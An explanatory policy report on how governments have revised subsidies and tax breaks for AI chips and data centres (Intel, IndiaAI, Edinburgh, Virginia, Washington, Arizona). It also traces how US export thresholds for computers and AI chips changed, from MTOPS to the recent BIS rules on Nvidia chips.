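Under Germany's monthly formula, the regulator announced the November 2012 rate only at the end of October. This short notice did little harm because the law had set the range in advance and missing a month cost an owner at most 2.8%. Long notice matters more when the cut is large, but it also gives developers time to rush projects through before the cut. A government can avoid much of this trade-off by making smaller cuts.

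If a large cut is unavoidable, the cut-off date for protection matters. When Germany lowered its tariffs in April 2012, it let rooftop plants keep the old rate until the end of June if their owners had applied for a grid connection before 24 February, according to the industry summary *Zusammenfassung der wichtigsten Änderungen der EEG-Solarstromförderung* (2012). Its 2014 reform similarly protected plants that had approval before 23 January and were running by the end of the year, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Germany reforms its renewable energy law* (2014). Paperwork submitted after the cut-off didn't count, so only projects already under way had a reason to hurry. The American deadline was a year away, which gave developers time to start projects just to keep the credit.

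Germany's formula would be hard to copy for data centres. By August 2012 the country had about 1.2 million solar plants, so the total changed fairly smoothly from month to month. A single large data centre could push a national total from below its target to far above it. The next developer would then face a steep subsidy cut even if computing had not become cheaper. An auction, or a payment linked to published chip prices, would avoid that problem.

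## How have subsidies for AI computing and chips been revised?

Governments have revised most of these subsidies because they needed money for other things or because a new government disliked the terms it inherited. Cheaper computing was the main reason in only one case, India's subsidised chip rental, where repeated bidding lowers the price. The effects on existing recipients have varied widely. The United States took shares in Intel in return for grants it had already awarded, Washington State began taxing equipment that existing data centres had expected to buy tax-free, and Arizona closed its tax break mainly to newcomers.

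### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $53 billion for chip-related activities in the United States. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion of this for new factories. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* reports that the payments depended on milestones such as finishing construction or reaching a production target. Milestones protect the government from paying for unfinished factories, but the company has to spend money before it gets paid. By August 2025, Intel had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs and received about $2.2 billion.

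By then, the Trump administration had set out to reopen the awards. Engadget's *Trump administration reportedly eyes renegotiating CHIPS Act awards* describes how the administration planned to delay some payments and objected to clauses on union labour and affordable childcare. Officials also disliked that Intel and other recipients had announced expansion in China. The Taiwanese company GlobalWafers, which expected $406 million, learned that the conditions of its award were under review because some conflicted with the president's executive orders.

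With Intel, the department asked for shares. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, after a senator had questioned his investments in Chinese companies. They met four days later, and Trump praised him. On 18 August, a Commerce official called Intel's finance chief with the proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), an opinion column, quotes board minutes that emerged in a shareholder's lawsuit. According to the minutes, the official told Intel not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and warned that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Intel signed on 22 August. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date gives the terms:

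- Commerce would pay $5.695 billion of the unpaid grant early, in return for 274.6 million shares.
- Intel would put another 158.7 million shares in escrow and release them as it received up to $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for the government.
- Commerce would get the right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business fell below 51%.

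Intel received early payment, and Commerce also dropped some of the company's obligations, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the day the deal closed. Intel no longer had to meet the project milestones, share cash flow above set thresholds with the government, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law required. It still couldn't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries stayed in force.

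Intel's other shareholders paid for this deal. According to the Los Angeles Times, all 433 million shares were worth $10.7 billion at the time of the deal, or about $24.70 each. At that price, the first 274.6 million shares were worth about $6.8 billion, and Intel received $5.7 billion for them. If Intel would never have received the rest of its grant otherwise, it sold those shares at a discount of about 16%. If it would have received the whole grant anyway, it gave away $6.8 billion of shares to get the money sooner and with fewer conditions. The actual cost to shareholders depends on how likely Intel was to meet the old milestones and how likely the government was to pay if it did.

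The public also gave up the milestones that tied payment to finished factories, which were the purpose of the grant. The new terms discourage Intel from selling its chip-making business but don't require it to complete any particular plant. In exchange, the government got a stake in Intel. The full stake would be worth $27.1 billion at the 1 December 2026 price of $62.54 a share, down from $61.7 billion at the June peak. Both figures include shares still in escrow. Intel released about 24 million of the escrowed shares in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kasanmascheff. Those and the 274.6 million shares issued at the start are worth about $18.7 billion at the December price.

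The minutes suggest that Intel wasn't free to insist on its old terms, although they come from a lawsuit that a shareholder, Richard Paisner, filed in March 2026 to undo the deal. Falling revenue and a need for cash also weakened Intel's position. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated better terms and got the money sooner, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in May.

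A change of administration, not a change in chip prices or capabilities, explains the timing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's stake in Intel as a return on money "already committed under the Biden administration", according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). The administration also called the stake a matter of national security. Intel warned investors in its August filing that Commerce could amend the new agreement on its own to comply with future federal laws, so that agreement isn't a firm promise either.

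### A larger tax credit and amended grants

Congress had meanwhile raised another chip subsidy, the tax credit for building chip factories, from 25% to 35% in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The higher rate covers factories that enter service after 2025. A company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying factory therefore receives $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, even if it began building when the rate was 25%. In that case, the extra $1 billion can't have persuaded the company to start, but it may help it finish or expand. Intel would have to spend about $57 billion on qualifying factories to gain as much from the higher rate as it received in the August payment.

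This change benefited chip companies at taxpayers' expense. Cheaper wind and solar equipment had been one argument for ending support for those industries, but Congress didn't apply similar reasoning to chips. It wanted more domestic factories, and the only milestone it can enforce through the credit is that the factory enters service.

A later revision looks more like an update. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, had an award of up to $1.5 billion to modernise factories in New York and Vermont and build a new one. In October 2026 the Commerce Department redirected up to $955 million of it towards chips that carry data as light, a type of fast communications chip, and advanced packaging. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* reports that the total stayed the same and that the company agreed to raise its investment at the existing sites to $5 billion. Data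 centres need more of these products, so the change fits the purpose of the original grant. The government is also taking a stake of about 4% in GlobalFoundries under a separate agreement.

The US Department of Commerce now asks for shares when it makes new awards. In July 2026 it announced plans to give seven companies up to $874 million for research and to take minority stakes in them, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. Four more companies accepted a similar condition in October for awards totaling up to $389 million, ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* reports. Unlike Intel, these companies can weigh the cost of giving up shares before they commit any money. Giving up shares also makes the subsidy smaller than the announced sum. A company that receives $100 million for shares worth $80 million gains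 $20 million, plus whatever it would have cost to raise the other $80 million elsewhere.

### India's price per GPU-hour

India subsidises computing time instead of factories. Under the government's IndiaAI Mission, private companies rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, to universities, start-ups and public bodies. The companies bid an hourly price for each category of chip. According to NeGD (2025), a government body for digital projects, the lowest bidder in a category joins the list of approved suppliers first, and others can join if they match its price. A company that bids 140 rupees when the lowest bid is 115 must accept 115 or stay out of that category.

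In the first round, ten companies qualified and offered 18,693 GPUs, against a target of 10,000. Their average price was 115.85 rupees an hour, 42% below the market price, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, in February. By March, the approved suppliers were offering 14,517 GPUs at the lowest prices, according to another answer to the Rajya Sabha. Some bidders had probably decided not to match those prices.

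The government then pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users. On a price of 115.85 rupees, it pays about 46 and the user pays about 70. If the price falls to 100, the government pays 40 and the user pays 60. The subsidy therefore falls with the price of computing without anyone changing the formula. Later in the programme, when 34,381 GPUs were available, the average subsidised price was 65 rupees, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*.

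India's government reopens the bidding in rounds. ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* reports that prices for similar models fell by 4 to 1,234 rupees an hour between the first and second rounds. The largest cut was presumably for a unit of eight GPUs, since the cut is about ten times the average price of a single GPU. In the third round the lowest prices changed slightly, and officials asked suppliers from earlier rounds to match them. One supplier lowered its price without adding any hardware.

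This goes further than the German solar auctions, in which each winner kept its price throughout its contract. According to CIO Insider, Indian suppliers have a place on the list for 36 months, which the government can extend by 12. But a later bidder can undercut the price they first offered. Suppose a GPU and its share of the server cost 2 million rupees, and the supplier rents it out for 70% of the year with running costs of 30 rupees per hour of use. The supplier would recover its money in 3.8 years at a rental price of 115 rupees an hour, or 4.7 years at 100 rupees. Both periods are longer than 36 months, so the supplier would need an extension or other customers.

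*Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports that bidders in the fourth round had a similar complaint. They thought rising costs and short contracts could make large investments hard to sustain. Low prices help researchers only if suppliers keep adding machines. A rule that every supplier must match the lowest price passes savings on to users quickly when hardware gets cheaper, but when costs rise it is a poor way to attract companies like Yotta, an Indian data-centre company that offered 17,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in that round.

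### Britain's cancelled supercomputer

Britain cut its planned subsidies after a change of government, and chip prices had little to do with it. In October 2023, the University of Edinburgh announced plans for a supercomputer 50 times faster than any in the country. The Conservative government of the time promised £800 million for it. Labour won the 2024 election and dropped the project that August, calling the promise "unfunded", according to Villegas (2025) in *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project*. Labour also dropped another £500 million of planned AI spending. The Conservatives insisted they had fully funded the supercomputer, according to The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn*.

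The dispute seems to centre on the fact that a minister can announce a project for which the Treasury has never set money aside. But the university had relied on the promise. It had already spent about £30 million on a building for the machine, according to Particle.news' *UK Reinstates £750 Million Funding for Edinburgh Supercomputer*.

In June 2025 the same Labour government restored up to £750 million in its spending review. Construction had begun by 25 June 2026. *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), from EPCC, the university's computing centre, reports that the building is expected to be finished in autumn 2027. Particle.news had earlier reported that the machine would be working by early 2027.

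The machine was cancelled because of the change of government and revived because of the spending review. If performance per pound improved at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured in dollars, the same budget would buy nearly 40% more computing after a ten-month delay. Chip shortages may have removed some of that gain, and British scientists had to do without the machine in the meantime. Any saving was unintended, since nobody in government gave cheaper chips as the reason for waiting.

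### Tax exemptions for data centres

American states have long exempted data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. TechRadar's *'A self-inflicted hit'* reported that 37 states still had some incentive of this kind in spring 2026. The exemptions usually have no annual limit, so their cost depends on how much equipment companies buy.

Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere, has lost far more revenue to its tax exemption than it forecast. When legislators created the exemption in 2008, they expected it to cost up to $1.54 million a year. By 2026, Senate lawmakers put the loss at $1.6 billion, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. At Virginia's 5.3% tax rate, the forecast was equivalent to about $29 million of equipment a year, but companies reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases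 in fiscal year 2025.

The Senate wanted to end the exemption on 1 January 2027 instead of in 2035, and the House wanted to keep it. They settled on a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use from July 2026 to June 2028. A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would pay about $9.6 million a year. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, so the tax can recover at most about three eighths of what the exemption costs.

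Companies had signed agreements with the state to qualify for the exemption, and those that met higher investment and job targets could keep it until 2040 or 2050. The state has left the exemption unchanged, but National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax but Stops Short of Repealing Data Center* (2026) notes that operators owe the new tax regardless of when their sites opened or whether they claimed the exemption. The Czech levy on solar income similarly took money back from existing plants without lowering their tariff. Virginia's tax has an end date, but some legislators intend to try again in 2027 to repeal the exemption.

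The case for cutting the exemption was based on its low return to the state as well as its growing cost. State auditors estimated that each dollar of lost revenue brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. That estimate excludes construction jobs and local tax revenue, which even the senator leading the attempt to end the exemption called a bright spot.

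Washington State made a narrower cut, but it affected existing sites more directly. From 1 July 2026, its data centres pay sales tax when they replace old servers, though the first set of servers in a new data centre remains exempt. The state also ended exemption certificates for refurbished rural sites, which could have lasted until 2048 under the old law. An owner who replaces $100 million of servers now pays $6.5 million in state tax and, at the average local rate, about $2.1 million more. Owners typically replace their servers every three to five years, according to Ford (2026) in *Data center tax break close to getting zapped by WA Legislature*.

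The law affects about 60 taxpayers. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Multiple Agency Fiscal Note Summary* (2026) estimates that the law will raise $63.1 million for the state and $20.2 million for local governments in its first year. Legislators stated in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6231* (2026) that they wanted the money to maintain essential services. A budget official said that data centres had created fewer permanent jobs than the state had hoped and had become major users of electricity.

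Opponents told legislators that the change broke a contract with companies that had relied on their certificates, according to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026). The tax is prospective in the sense that it applies only to servers that owners haven't yet bought. But an owner who built in 2023 expecting to replace servers tax-free several times has lost part of what made the building worthwhile. One senator warned that investment would go to neighbouring Oregon. Oregon then passed a one-year pause on its own data-centre tax breaks in March, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1*.

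Arizona paused its data center tax exemption for three years from July 2026. The pause was a budget compromise, as the governor had wanted a full repeal. It covers new applications and renewals, and the governor's office expects it to save about $57 million, according to ABC15's *Why Arizona has frozen state tax breaks for data centers*. In the commentary *Arizona's data center moratorium is only the beginning*, state legislator Cavero (2026) argues that lawmakers designed the 2013 incentives for a very different industry.

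She signed the budget on 13 June, which left companies more than two weeks to apply. *Arizona's pause on data center tax breaks prompts rush before deadline* reports that they filed 113 applications in the last two weeks of June, while the state had approved only 83 in the previous 13 years. Applying was a cheap way to keep the tax break available, because a developer then has five years to reach the required investment. Some applications may fail, and many cover extra buildings at existing projects, but if a good share succeed, Arizona could lose much of the revenue it expected from the pause. Germany had avoided such a rush in 2012 by protecting only rooftop projects whose paperwork predated a cutoff that had already passed.

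One of the 113 applicants, a developer planning a $25 billion project, said the tax break probably wouldn't decide whether a data centre went ahead, even though she had campaigned to keep it. She worried instead that the pause would make companies think Arizona didn't want them.

### What drove the revisions

| Case | Change | Existing recipients | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | $5.7 billion of grants paid early in return for shares | Under the new terms | New administration |
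| US chip tax credit, 2025 | 25% to 35% | Unfinished factories gained | Wish for more domestic factories |
| GlobalFoundries, 2026 | Up to $955 million redirected | Award amended, same total | Demand for different products |
| IndiaAI | Lower prices after new bids | Officials asked earlier suppliers to match | Market prices |
| Edinburgh, 2024–25 | £800 million dropped, up to £750 million restored | University had spent about £30 million | New government, then a budget decision |
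| Virginia, 2026 | Electricity tax of up to $600 million a year | Taxed | Cost to the state budget |
| Washington, 2026 | Replacement servers taxed | Taxed on new purchases | State budget |
| Arizona, 2026 | Three-year pause | Keep exemptions, but no renewals | Budget and doubts about benefits |

No government in the table cut a subsidy because AI models had become more capable. The GlobalFoundries amendment comes closest, since newer data centres need different components, but it redirected funding without reducing it.

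"Cost" can also mean either the price of a unit of computing or the government's total bill. In India, the price of an hour of computing fell. In Virginia, the state's bill rose because companies bought far more equipment, even as each dollar bought more computing. If the unit price falls by a third while companies buy three times as many units, a tax exemption costs the state twice as much. A yearly limit on the total exemption would have contained Virginia's bill, while a subsidy that fell in line with chip prices would have done little to contain it. Spain lacked roughly this kind of limit when its solar capacity passed eight times its target.

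### How far the renewable-energy comparison holds

Spain could cut payments to solar plants and expect them to keep running because they work for decades with little new investment. A data centre needs new servers every few years, and its owner can choose to put them somewhere else. Washington's revenue estimate depends on owners continuing to replace servers in the state. The option to move gives companies some protection against subsidy cuts that solar investors lacked, at least while other states want them. That protection weakens near the end of a site's useful life, or where a similar grid connection is hard to find elsewhere.

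Because the equipment has a short life, governments can also make shorter subsidy commitments. A government that stops paying after two years withholds 90% of a 20-year subsidy but only half of a four-year one. India's 36-month listing could be a reasonable length for a commitment on chips if the price held throughout. For a building that will house five generations of servers, a commitment covering only the first isn't enough, and the state should specify at the start whether the subsidy covers replacement servers.

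The recipients also differ in number and wealth. Germany had about 1.2 million solar plants, many of them on people's roofs, while Washington's change affects about 60 taxpayers. A government can negotiate individually with a small number of companies. This let Commerce and GlobalFoundries adjust an award to new products, and it let officials pressure Intel in a way that would be impossible with a million households. Large technology companies can also absorb a higher tax more easily than a family with a solar loan can absorb a lower tariff, so there is less hardship to weigh against the saving. But Intel, though large, was vulnerable because it was short of cash and had already spent the money that its grant was meant to reimburse.

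High demand makes the effect of a broken promise harder to see. Solar developers in Spain needed the tariff to make a profit, and building collapsed when it ended. Data-centre operators invested $48.6 billion in Virginia in a single year and may keep building without any exemption. Strong demand would explain that even if they no longer trusted the state. The effect of lost trust would appear later, if demand weakened and Virginia had to offer more than its neighbours to attract the same project. It is too early to tell whether the 2026 changes have had this effect, and a count of new buildings in 2027 will mostly reflect plans that companies made before the changes.

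Germany's solar formula mostly lowered payments, which suited an industry whose equipment was getting steadily cheaper. But chip rental prices can rise when factories can't keep up with demand, as India's bidders found. A subsidy linked to computing prices would therefore need to rise as well as fall, or suppliers would leave the programme when researchers most needed help with the cost.

National security gives governments a reason to intervene that they seldom had with solar panels, and it can justify both demands on companies and support for them. The Trump administration used it to justify taking a stake in Intel. But a government that depends on a domestic chip maker also can't easily let that company fail, and Congress raised the tax credit the same summer. Kasanmascheff reports that in the Intel lawsuit, Commerce maintains that its secretary may choose which conditions to attach to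 a CHIPS Act grant. A company that accepts such a grant should therefore value it at less than its face amount.

Several of the solar lessons apply despite these differences. Arizona's applicants behaved as German developers did in December, so a government shouldn't leave a cheap way to claim the old terms after it announces a large cut. Virginia's electricity tax confirms that a promise about one payment offers little protection if the state can tax something else. An upfront grant for a finished stage of a factory is safer for a company than money that arrives years after the company has spent its own, as Intel found when most of its award was still unpaid.

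## How have United States export thresholds for computers and AI chips changed?

Between 1993 and 2002, the United States raised its export limit for computers nearly a thousandfold, and in 2006 it replaced the performance measure the limit was based on. Since 2022 it has both tightened and loosened its limits on AI chips, sometimes within months. Hardware kept getting faster in both periods, and officials usually gave that as their reason for loosening the limits. But lobbying by manufacturers and negotiations with China often better explain when the limits changed and where officials set them.

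### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1992 the Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that controls were fairly simple then because the world had only a few supercomputers and American companies had made almost all of them. Japan, the other main producer, had agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with the United States. When the United States raised its threshold under that agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

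From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan and could sell almost nothing to Iran or North Korea. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in a middle group called tier 3, where military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian ones until 2000. The table shows the general limit up to 1994 and the civilian limit for tier 3 after that.

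| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts seven revisions and notes that most came in the last two years. Faster hardware can't easily explain the whole increase, because even if computers had doubled in speed every year, a limit of 195 that kept pace with them would have reached only about 50,000 after eight years. The two largest steps came in 1994 and 1996, soon after the Cold War, when the government had decided to loosen controls.

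### The 1998 act

By 1997, Russia had reportedly evaded US licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where the Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb, and a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. That year Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which still let the president raise the export threshold but required him to explain each increase and wait before it took effect.

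Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and any objection meant that the exporter needed a licence. American officials also had to check afterwards where the computer was. If the president wanted to raise the 2,000 figure, he had to send Congress a report on three subjects:

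1. whether foreign companies already sold computers between the old level and the new one
2. all the military uses of such computers
3. how those uses would affect US national security

The new level could not take effect until six months after the report to Congress, a long time in computing. President Clinton told Congress of an increase in July 1999, and it took effect on 1 February 2000. That same day, his administration announced the next increase, which took effect on 14 August. It announced another on 30 August, so by its own account each limit was out of date almost as soon as it applied.

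In October 2000 Congress shortened a waiting period to 60 days, apparently the one for raising the export limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the change as a cut in the 120 days' notice for removing a country from tier 3. But the increase in the limits announced on 2 January 2002 took effect 62 days later, while Latvia's removal from tier 3, announced at the same time, had to wait 180 days.

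To raise the limit, the president only had to submit a report, even a poor one, and wait. Congress could block the increase only by passing another law.

### What GAO found in 2002

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began in August 2001, when an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Company representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture sales in China if the limit stayed at 85,000 MTOPS. Such a server's performance was close to 190,000 MTOPS.

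The president's report to Congress repeated the prediction and named ten companies that would make the servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one as of May 2002. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. A market research firm had no record of anyone shipping such a server in the first quarter of 2002.

The Commerce Department could have checked the claim with a formal study of foreign availability. Officials said they hadn't done one because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials also said they lacked the resources. The department told GAO that it had consulted other agencies and analysed the world market, but it produced no document showing this. The material it did supply came largely from the coalition's letter and the manufacturers' websites.

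The old limit did not appear to be losing American companies much business. In 2001 they applied for 16 licences to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the main competitor, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year.

The president's report was weaker still on the other two subjects. It asserted that fast computers would be of little use to countries without experience using them, but it didn't discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. A study by the US nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that 10,000 MTOPS would already be significantly useful to Chinese weapons designers. Computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials admitted that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they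 could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign military.

The State Department conceded that the report had gaps but defended the decision. It argued that nobody could control fast computers effectively any more, because a buyer could link many ordinary ones into a cluster. The argument has some merit. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a new desktop computer in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so between 16 and 32 of them would have had a nominal total of about 190,000. But the Defense Department had found in October 2001 that a cluster didn't match a single machine of the same nominal speed, and clusters built without a manufacturer's software were harder to run. Under the new limit, foreign buyers could avoid these problems by buying a single machine.

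GAO published these findings in August 2002, five months after the new limit took effect. Earlier reviews had found similar faults in the justifications for previous increases, and the departments had not acted on the recommendations. The 1998 act specified the evidence that the president had to provide, which made it possible to show that the justification was poor, but it gave nobody the power to delay an increase until the evidence was adequate.

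### Why MTOPS had to go

MTOPS measured a computer's theoretical speed, which depended heavily on how fast its processors ran. It did not account for how long the machine took to fetch data from memory or how quickly its processors could exchange results, both of which affect real performance. It also worked badly for clusters. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments called it a poor basis for export controls, and three reports in 2000 and 2001, from Congress's auditors, a defence advisory board and a think tank, recommended abandoning it.

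The White House partly agreed. In January 2001 Clinton said he would prefer to end the controls on fast computers because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the 1998 act required them. He recommended that the next administration seek repeal. The House of Representatives voted against repeal in May 2003, by 217 to 207. The Commerce Department had meanwhile told GAO that it needed a change in the law to replace MTOPS. The 1998 act, which was meant to make officials think harder about each new threshold, therefore helped keep MTOPS in use even though almost nobody defended it.

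The United States coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 33 members. The United States had raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the other members' agreement, while the Arrangement's limit stayed at 28,000. In December 2005 the members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in 2006.

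Adjusted peak performance measures how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can do per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. The formula multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for computers with vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, and by 0.3 for other computers. This measure was closer to what scientific and weapons calculations need, but it was still a theoretical speed, and critics objected that the government was replacing one relative measure with another.

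### Chips designed to fit the limits

BIS first set performance limits for AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a TPP of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which was just as fast, but its links carried only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also slowed the links on its newer H100 to make the H800.

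Slower links between chips make it harder to train one model on many chips, but engineers can partly work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule. BIS dropped link speed from the definition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own. It also added performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. This is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres:

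Performance density = TPP / area

Without a density limit, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6. It needed a licence because the new density limit was 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, even though its TPP was only half the main limit. Exporters had to notify BIS before exporting some chips that fell below the licensing limits. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

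Nvidia redesigned its product again, this time as the H20. The chip had a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400, and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9. It had about 15% of the H100's speed but higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. Bandwidth matters a great deal when people use a finished model.

Nvidia had built the A800, H800 and H20 because of the limits, so each revision responded partly to products that the previous version had prompted. The revisions also repeated old faults. Critics of MTOPS had complained that it left out memory and the connections between processors. BIS counted the connections at first but stopped a year later, and it had yet to count a chip's memory bandwidth.

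The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made more revisions before the next change of administration. It issued clarifications in April 2024, announced in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024). That December it made further changes, including controls on high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists two more rules from January 2025, one requiring chip factories to check their customers and the other setting out a worldwide plan.

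### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the worldwide plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS would presume approval of licences for many other countries until they reached a national cap. A buyer outside the restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

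Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. A company with a million chips could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia, for example. The rule also required licences for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

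Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reports that foreign governments had complained of being shut out of AI, and that Nvidia and other chipmakers had lobbied against the curbs. Some members of Congress feared that countries facing a cap would buy from China instead. NBC Los Angeles' *Jensen Huang says U.S. chip restrictions have cut Nvidia's China market share* reports that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said export controls had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. Huang had an obvious interest in looser controls, and his figure concerned the older limits on China more than the Diffusion Rule.

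The policy changed because a new administration wanted a different one, not because a new chip or discovery in those four months had made the caps wrong. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to publish it. During that time the old rule formally remained in place, though BIS had told companies to ignore it. A cloud company that had changed its building plans to meet the 7% limit had wasted the effort.

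### Two reversals on chips for China

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. There was a technical case for this, because the H20 was good at running finished models and reasoning models had increased the amount of computing used for that. But Nvidia had designed the chip to meet the limits then published, and it had to write off billions of dollars.

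In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. In August Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The H20 chip had not changed since April, so technology can't explain the reversal.

The United States loosened its controls more for the much faster H200. In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Huang had lobbied for months. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times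 that of the H20.

The new limits fit existing products closely. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example beside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the speed of a server that manufacturers hoped to sell. In both cases, officials seem to have started from a product and set the limit to fit it.

An exporter also has to meet conditions unrelated to a chip's speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what customers in the United States have received. This cap limits the total computing power that China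 gets from each product, which a speed limit alone doesn't do.

The Financial Express reports that chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff. Like the 15% share of H20 revenue, the tariff gives the government a financial interest in the sales it licenses.

The January notice covers the three subjects in the 1998 act no better than the 2001 report did. Its explanation of the change does not estimate how many comparable chips Chinese companies could make or identify the military uses of chips below 21,000 TPP. BIS justified the new policy mainly by the benefits of American leadership in AI, and relied on the policy's conditions to prevent harm. A 2018 law on export controls let BIS make the change immediately, without prior notice or public comment, and the rule took effect on the day of publication.

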